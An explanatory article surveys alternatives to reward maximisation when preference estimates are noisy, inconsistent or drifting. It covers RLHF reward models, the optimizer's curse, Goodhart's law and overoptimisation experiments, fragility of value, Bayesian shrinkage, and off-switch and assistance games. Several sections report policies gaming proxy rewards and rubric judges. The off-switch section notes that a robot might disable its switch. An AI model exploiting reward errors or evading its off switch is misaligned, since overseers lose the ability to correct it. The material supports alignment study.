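# Alternatives to reward maximisation when preference estimates are noisy, inconsistent or drifting

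## What does an AI maximise when it maximises estimated preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the action, and adjusts its behaviour so that high scores become more frequent. The reward function is the rule that assigns these scores to outcomes or actions, with higher scores meaning better ones. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, possibly with an element of chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

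An engineer can write a thermostat's reward function in one line, but nobody can do that for a household robot or a chatbot. Hand-written rules that look adequate often have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid the penalties for playing on. The usual remedy is to estimate the reward function from human judgements and then train the agent on the estimate. Two research groups independently introduced early forms of this idea in 2011. It became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) after OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

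The estimate can go wrong because the judgements are noisy or contradict one another, or because people change what they want. Researchers have proposed several objectives to replace plain maximisation, and which one makes sense depends on which of these problems is present.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible response y, and this distribution is its policy. The starting policy also serves as the reference policy, a trusted baseline that later training should not move the model too far from.

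People then compare responses. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Neither poem is correct, but a reader can still pick a favourite. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that people are asked to compare because they recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. In a typical example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for help with an email to a professor about a late assignment, and a polite apology with a new deadline is preferred to "just say you were busy". OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard.

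To turn wins and losses into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response i has a hidden strength pᵢ, and that the chance of i beating j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If r is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In this formula, the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives each response an even chance. The labeller picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the difference is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks whichever looks higher at that moment. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like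 curve.

The reward model is a neural network that computes r for any prompt and response. Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

This loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower. In the second case, training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

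The difference between two responses' estimated rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would pick the first over the second. Adding the same constant to every response's reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The estimated reward is thus a forecast of labellers' choices, and a high reward does not establish that a response is good for the person who receives it.

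### From a reward model to a policy

The last stage adjusts the policy so that its responses score well. The standard objective, which the policy π should make as large as possible, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average estimated reward of the responses that π produces. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy π₀, equal to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a weight β that the developer sets. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from π₀ as the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when π gives high probability to responses that π₀ would rarely produce.

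This problem has an exact solution. Changing the sign and dividing by β turns it into a search for the policy with the smallest average of log(π / π₀) − r / β. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and a reweighted copy of the reference policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the reweighted copy:

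π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels against Z(x), which is fortunate, since the comparisons never fixed it.

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their estimated rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring one appears 73% of the time after optimisation with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. The formula amplifies the gap whether it is real or an accident of the labelling. Halpern and colleagues, whose β is the inverse of the one used here, warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can become large errors in the policy.

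Reinforcement learning only approximates this solution. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the labelled pairs. Lambert stresses that it solves the same problem. The policy still implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of π / π₀.

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without further training of the policy. A larger n optimises more strongly for the reward model's score, much as a smaller β does. In a variant called rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the model on the top-scoring responses, usually chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

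KL-regularised training and best-of-n maximise at different times. KL-regularised training does so while adjusting the policy's weights, and the trained policy then produces responses without computing any reward. Best-of-n maximises anew for every answer. Both methods raise a score that predicts labellers' choices. Past some point, that score can keep rising while the true reward, which would express what people want, starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

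### Where training still uses learned rewards

Since 2025, much of the training has used a second kind of reward, in which a program scores tasks with checkable answers. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, the program checks the answer for 77 and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 were the first big successes of this approach, and Lambert reports that most set-ups for mathematics and code now use no learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a program returns the same score every time, needs almost no compute, and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit. It advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, because these rewards are less prone to overoptimisation.

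Developers still use learned rewards for tasks that no program can check. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on another open model, describes a similar split. Rule-based checkers handle logic, code and instruction following, and for tasks that cannot be checked, a learned model compares each response with a fixed reference answer. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training methods, so what is publicly known comes mainly from open models.

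Experimental evidence suggests that a learned reward model is hard to do without. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) tested each type of prompt with each type of reward. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on either. Training on chat prompts with a reward model worked almost as well as training on mathematics with a checker. Gains on open-ended requests required a reward model, and with a checker they levelled off whatever the prompts. The models were small and answered without extended reasoning, so there is some doubt about how far the result applies to the largest systems.

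Rubrics fall between the two kinds of reward. For each prompt, developers obtain a list of criteria, often written by another AI model, and an AI judge marks the response against the list. This allows essays and research reports to be checked to some extent, but the score is still an estimate. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

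### One reward function, none, or several

The instruction "maximise the reward function that expresses these people's preferences" is usable if exactly one such function exists, apart from an arbitrary constant. Zeng and colleagues state the classical conditions for representing preferences this way. The preferences must be complete, meaning that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the preference estimates are merely noisy, the function exists but nobody observes it directly. If the preferences are inconsistent, no such function exists, and if they change over time, there are several.

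**Noise.** A woman has always liked dark chocolate better than milk chocolate. Working through a long questionnaire, she ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Her true reward function exists, and the slips even carry information about it: under the Bradley–Terry formula, winning 90% of the time corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. (If she never slipped, no finite gap would fit best, and the estimate would grow without limit.)

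Slips are only one source of error. Labellers have never judged most of the responses a policy produces, so the reward model has to extrapolate to new responses, prompts and people. AI models now supply many of the labels, at under a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgement. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias that all the labels share.

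The estimate is r̂(y) = r(y) + e(y), where r(y) is the true value of response y and e(y) is the error. The goal of finding the response with the highest r is well defined, but picking the response with the highest r̂ solves a different problem, and it is a mistake to treat the two as the same.

Preferences can be too inconsistent for any reward function to represent. Suppose someone comparing three flats, two at a time, prefers A to B because it is cheaper, B to C because it gets more light, and C to A because it is closer to work. A reward function matching these choices would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

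A single circle like this in a small set of answers might be a slip. But if the person repeats the comparisons many times and each winner keeps winning two times out of three, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69, at every step. The three gaps would add up to about 2.1, but gaps around a circle must add up to zero, so no set of rewards can fit. Changing the formula does not help, as long as a higher reward means better than even odds of winning. Training will still produce a reward model, because some set of scores always has the lowest loss, and the policy will then maximise scores that match nobody's ranking.

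Disagreement within a group is easy to miss in preference data. If six labellers out of ten firmly prefer blunt advice and four firmly prefer gentle advice, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of bluntness and reproduces the 60% exactly. One hesitant labeller who chose bluntness six times in ten would produce the same gap. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training treats labellers as interchangeable and conflict between them as noise around a shared truth. If the conflict is real, there is no shared reward function for the data to reveal, and fitting the model amounts to deciding how much each side counts. The AI has nothing to maximise until somebody chooses a rule for settling the conflict.

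When a person's preferences change over time, "maximise his reward function" is ambiguous unless it specifies a date. For example, a man tells his bookshop in January that he wants crime novels, but by October he reads history and finds crime dull. Both rankings are complete and consistent, and the bookshop may know both without error. In January, it has to place an order for him that will arrive in October. It could maximise his January preferences, his October preferences, or some average of the two, and each of these problems has a clear answer.

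Standard training does not address this question because reinforcement learning was developed for problems in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences, as Lambert writes, "constantly drift". Labellers' preferences can shift even within one long session of comparisons, which the training procedure treats as independent. A reward model fitted to undated answers from January and October blends the preferences from both months, weighted by how many answers came from each. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of this blend more precise, but it would not make the blend the right thing to maximise.

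The bookshop's recommendations may also have changed the man's taste. If so, the shop's policy helps determine the reward function he will have in October, and therefore how well the policy appears to have served him.

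## Why does the option with the highest estimated reward tend to disappoint?

Noisy estimates can be right on average for every option and still be too high, on average, for the option that ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for business analysts who rank projects by estimated value and pick the first, but the argument applies to any procedure that maximises an estimate.

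Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

The effect does not depend on the bell curve. Let c be the chosen option and b the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the general case in one line:

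r̂(c) − r(c) ≥ r̂(c) − r(b) ≥ r̂(b) − r(b).

The left-hand side is the disappointment. The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is b does not depend on them. The disappointment therefore averages zero or more.

The expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. For equally good options, it averages 0.56 standard deviations with two, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, puts it at about 2 with thirty. With n options it can't exceed √(2 log n), which is 5.3 for a million. Best-of-n selection follows the same procedure as the analyst, but chooses among n responses instead of projects.

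Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, widening the gap so that the best option stood out more. The disappointment figures below come from their 2007 correction to the article, because a simulation error had made the original figures too small. For a gap of 1, the article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

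| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors that all the options share do less damage than errors that differ between options. Suppose two options are equally good, and the analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an overrated one. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option is overrated only half the time, and there is no disappointment on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an estimate that is off by the same constant everywhere does no harm under best-of-n, however large n is.

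A choice can disappoint and still be right, because picking the highest estimate is the best available policy if the three estimates are equally reliable and the analyst knows nothing else. *The optimizer's curse*, a statistics blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same problem, makes this point and places the mistake in the forecast of what the choice will bring. This no longer holds when some estimates are less reliable than others. If a reward model is accurate on ordinary responses and erratic on strange ones, a strange response is more likely to get the top score. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand.

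### Thin and heavy tails

The true reward may not keep rising with the estimate, which would make the disappointment harder to tolerate. Goodhart's law describes this risk. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

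*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when this is true. It models the estimate as true reward plus error, r̂ = r + e, and considers what happens when only the options with the highest estimates are kept and that fraction gets smaller and smaller. The outcome depends mainly on the tails of the distributions of r and e, which describe how quickly very large values become rare.

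If r and e are independent and normal, both with mean zero, then

E[r | r̂] = r̂ · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)).

When true reward and estimation error have equal variance, each extra point of estimated reward adds half a point of true reward on average. Selecting harder for estimated reward therefore increases both the disappointment and the true reward without limit, so it always helps.

Heavy tails change this. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the ways a high total can arise. Suppose an option's estimated reward is 8. If the true reward r and the error e are both standard normal, a split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as 8 and 0, so a high total usually contains substantial true reward. If instead both densities fall off much more slowly, like exp(−√x), the 8 and 0 split is about three times as likely as the even one. If the error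 also has a clearly heavier tail than the true reward, a high total is nearly always mostly error. In the limit of very high estimates, the selected options are on average no better than options picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how the expected true reward changes as one selects for higher estimates, assuming true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the expected true reward rises to a plateau, beyond which selecting for a higher estimate neither helps nor hurts. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, which appears when the errors follow a power law, the expected true reward rises, peaks and then falls back towards 0.5, its average without any selection.

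The fall happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, in proportion to the threshold. For one such distribution, errors above 4 average 6 and errors above 5 average 7.5. Suppose we keep only options with estimates above 5. An option worth 1 must have an error above 4 to be kept, and its estimate then averages 7. A worthless option must have an error above 5, and its estimate then averages 7.5, which is higher than the better option's.

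This can begin even with mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for power-law errors is to select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true reward. With a correlation of 0.9, that means selecting at least about the top half. Selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

As long as error and true reward are independent, selecting options with high estimated reward cannot do worse, on average, than choosing at random. For any given error x, an option passes a threshold t only if its true reward is at least t − x, and this condition cannot lower the average true reward. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* therefore objected to the title, arguing that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. The reply was that the title referred to "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning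 term for a model losing an old skill entirely while learning a new one.

Independence is also the assumption that critics of the post find hardest to believe. One of them wrote that smiling faces are a good sign of happy people, except in a world full of lifelike dummies. The error is then largest where a strong optimiser would end up. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is thicker for worse options. Harder selection then drives the expected true reward towards minus infinity.

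Harder selection can also fail under thin-tailed errors if the errors depend on the true reward. When true rewards are standard normal and errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 2, harder selection always helps. Removing the error from every option whose true reward lies outside the range −1 to 1 makes the estimates more accurate. But nearly all the top scores then belong to options inside that range with large positive errors, and the expected true reward levels off at about 1 as selection gets harder. These results all concern direct selection, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that heavy-tailed error can also make a KL penalty ineffective.

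### Measuring the rise and fall

Whether a real reward model's errors are thin-tailed or heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and answering it with human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The OpenAI researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

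The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for positive constants fitted separately to each method, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the fall, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

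Independent normal noise cannot explain these curves, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping.

Using a model as the gold standard is convenient, but the experiment then measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want, which can arise when labellers prefer an answer that only looks right. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same GPT-3 family. Where they share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores, so the real decline could be steeper than the measured one.

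The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the same effect appears in a newer one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions, using rubrics and a cheap AI judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Like Gao's gold model, the stronger judge is an imperfect measure of quality. But Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, and could not make one fall while the other rises. Dropping a random part of each rubric at every training step reduced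 the decline but did not prevent it.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids the problem of the gold standard by using legal questions with known answers. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points after training on a proxy reward. Of its answers, 141 changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, at a KL divergence below 0.01, so any initial phase in which training helped was very short.

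A rise followed by a fall is therefore common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other patterns that theory allows: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, deteriorates in a similar way at high KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also reports that reward models that reason in words before giving a score do better on validation tests than models that score immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy is trained against them.

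### What more data can and cannot remove

Collecting more labels reduces the disappointment caused by noise, but not the part caused by a bias the labels share. If ten equally good responses have estimated rewards with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the response with the highest estimate will fall short of it by 1.54 on average. A hundred times as many labels would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and the average shortfall to 0.15.

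Now suppose labellers consistently overrate one of the ten responses by a full point because it flatters them. More labels reduce the random errors but not this bias, so they make the wrong choice more likely. With unlimited labels, the random errors vanish and the flattering response is chosen every time, with a disappointment of exactly 1.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the same distinction in terms of learning theory. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample, and misspecification is the difference between the objective and what the developer intended. Both affect selection in the same way, however, and the tail results depend on how the errors are distributed across options, regardless of their source.

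Overoptimisation can occur without label noise. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model always picked the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise, but the gold score still fell. The proxies had been trained on too few kinds of response. More comparisons helped because they covered more kinds, but they could only bring a proxy closer to the gold model.

Even against the gold model, data buys improvement slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

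σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The same square root of a logarithm limits the highest of n noisy estimates, because both problems involve picking the best of many normal draws. When the amount of data limits the attainable gain, doubling that gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means going from roughly a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. A KL divergence much above log(pM) risks overoptimisation.

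The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise across responses, so the accompanying experiment is better evidence. It is a larger version of Gao's, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, and it also held with noisy labels.

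Maier and colleagues go further, arguing that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the error, so developers cannot know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument that the tail cannot be measured is persuasive, but their argument that it is probably heavy is weaker, because the theorems behind it cover only a handful of specific distributions. Developers can also look for the turning point during training, as Yang and colleagues did with their second judge, although they will find only the errors that the second judge does not share.

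### How wrong can an almost perfect estimate be?

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether strong optimisation could end in disaster even if training gives an AI values that agree with human values almost everywhere. In their model, f gives the human value of each state of the world and g gives the AI's. An optimiser is any procedure that raises the expected value of g as its power k increases and, in the limit, puts all the probability on states where g is close to its maximum. They call g catastrophic if every such optimiser drives human value to its minimum from every starting distribution that gives all states some chance.

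Their first setting is a world with finitely many states, each valued between 0 and 1. The developers can guarantee that f and g differ on at most a fraction δ of the states. If humans rate no state a perfect 1, and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic g passes this test whenever δ is at least one divided by the number of states. In other words, a single wrong state is enough. The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches:

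| Switches | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One optimiser that Cross and colleagues consider has the same formula as the best KL-regularised policy, with g as the reward and k equal to 1/β. If all four states are equally likely at first, the expected human value is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million states, and a guarantee that allows even one error among them does not rule out a catastrophic g. The requirement is less strict if humans rate several states as perfect, because a catastrophic g must then be wrong about all of those as well.

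In the second setting, the world is continuous and values vary smoothly from state to state. The guarantee is that f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance on states drawn from a test distribution. However strict this guarantee is, a catastrophic g can still satisfy it. The proof constructs g by adding a spike of height 1 to f at the worst state, so thin that the test almost never samples it. A reward model's average accuracy on test data has the same weakness, since it does not limit the error at the response with the highest score.

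The third setting gives the AI every attribute that humans care about, and g rises with each of them, as f does. The two can differ only in how they trade attributes off against each other. A restaurant's AI might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, but weight them so that it serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that, in bounded worlds, the AI's values can hold human value down to a level η if and only if humans rate at least one efficient state at η or lower.

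These theorems establish that such value functions exist, but Cross and colleagues say the theorems do not show that they are likely. It would be odd for training to produce a value function with a spike at the worst possible state. The results also describe the limit of unlimited optimising power. By contrast, in a 2026 model by Marklund and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, catastrophe is highly probable when the space of outcomes is large. Finding a probability for the fragility result would require knowing which wrong value functions training tends to produce, a question Cross and colleagues leave open.

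## Is it enough to maximise expected reward over everything the preferences might be?

The agents described so far treat their estimated reward as if it were the true one. A defender of maximisation can blame the estimate rather than the maximising. On this view, an agent should consider every reward function people might have, give each a probability based on the evidence, and choose the option with the highest average reward, weighted by these probabilities. In Bayesian statistics, the probabilities before the evidence are the prior, the updated probabilities are the posterior, and the average is the posterior mean. Smith and Winkler recommend this procedure to business analysts as "disciplined skepticism".

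### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an analyst's estimate has an error of standard deviation s. By the formula given earlier for independent normal errors, the posterior mean is then

estimate / (1 + s²).

Unreliable estimates shrink the most, which can reverse a ranking:

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Posterior mean |
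|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

If both errors had a standard deviation of 1, the posterior means would be 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B. Shrinkage would then halve the forecast for A without changing the choice.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the reversal with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes all hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice.

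The proof that a correct posterior removes the expected disappointment is short. Let m(y) be the posterior mean of option y, and let c be the option for which m is highest. The data determine which option c is, and the average true value of c, given those data, is m(c) by definition. Therefore

E[r(c) − m(c) | data] = 0.

This holds for any data, so it also holds on average. The raw estimates lack this property because they are unbiased for a given true value, but the analyst knows the estimates and has to guess the true values. For example, with three options and s = 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20 and the true value of the chosen option averages 0.60, which matches the formula.

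The proof does not require normal distributions. Even with the power-law errors that produce El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law, an agent with the correct posterior would choose an option with a more believable score over one with an implausibly high score. The *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, accordingly states that maximising expected utility over an ideal belief distribution would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allows.

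### Why an uncertain agent would defer

If an agent's beliefs are fixed, its uncertainty about the reward makes no difference to its behaviour. The average of several reward functions is itself a reward function, and the agent acts as if it were certain that the average was correct. Uncertainty matters only if the agent can learn more before it acts. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware that it might have misunderstood could have asked him whether he really meant to include food before granting the wish.

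Assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, formalise this idea. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines them as games in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, both their actions and a goal θ that the human knows. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and learns about it by watching the human. Its task is to maximise the expected total reward. Unlike an RLHF agent, which can gain by fooling the person who judges it, the assistant does not increase its reward by fooling the human, because the human's reactions are only evidence about the reward.

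The simplest assistance game has a single decision. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. Suppose the robot believes that U is 5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human lets the action go ahead only when U is positive, which is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. In general,

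E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting.

The result depends on the human deciding well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting in the example is worth 4 − 6ε, and acting at once becomes better when ε exceeds one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices:

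σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The product σ² · E[π′(U)] is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions depend closely on U. The product |μ| · P(C) is the expected loss if she intervened at random, regardless of U.

A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. The incentive also fades as the robot learns. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

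Later work has relaxed the assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis models an irrational human as minimising her own utility. In their version, the human makes mistakes because her reasoning is limited, and the robot learns from the preferences she reports. They prove that such a robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, which a reward model that outputs a single number does not do.

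### A written reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies when an engineer writes the reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests the robot on maps of grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava, which she never considered. If the robot takes the written reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

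Inverse reward design treats the written reward R′ as evidence about the true reward R. It assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind, so that

P(R | R′) ∝ P(R) · exp(λ · V(R, R′)) / Z(R).

V(R, R′) is the true reward earned in the training environment by a robot that optimises R′, λ measures the engineer's skill, and Z(R) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. There was no lava in training, so changing the reward for lava doesn't change V. The posterior for lava's reward is therefore the same as the prior, and the robot can detect that the written reward gives it no information about lava.

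Averaging discards this information. If the prior for lava is symmetrical around zero, the average reward for lava is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive through it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards, and in simple simulated maps it reliably avoided the lava. They also expect asking the engineer follow-up questions to be essential. A defender of averaging could reply that the prior was wrong, since anyone who knows robots would expect unfamiliar terrain to be harmful more often than helpful. That may be so, but averaging then depends on someone having put this knowledge into the prior.

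### Assistance games in practice

Assistance games are usually too hard to solve exactly, because the assistant has to plan for everything it might learn later. Until recently, experiments involved about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The goal is to build a house whose blueprint only the player can see. The assistant's neural network predicts the blueprint and the player's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose what to build or remove.

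Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. When the assistant had built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at the same task. It learned to build almost nothing because, early in training, most of its guesses about where to place blocks were wrong and reduced its reward.

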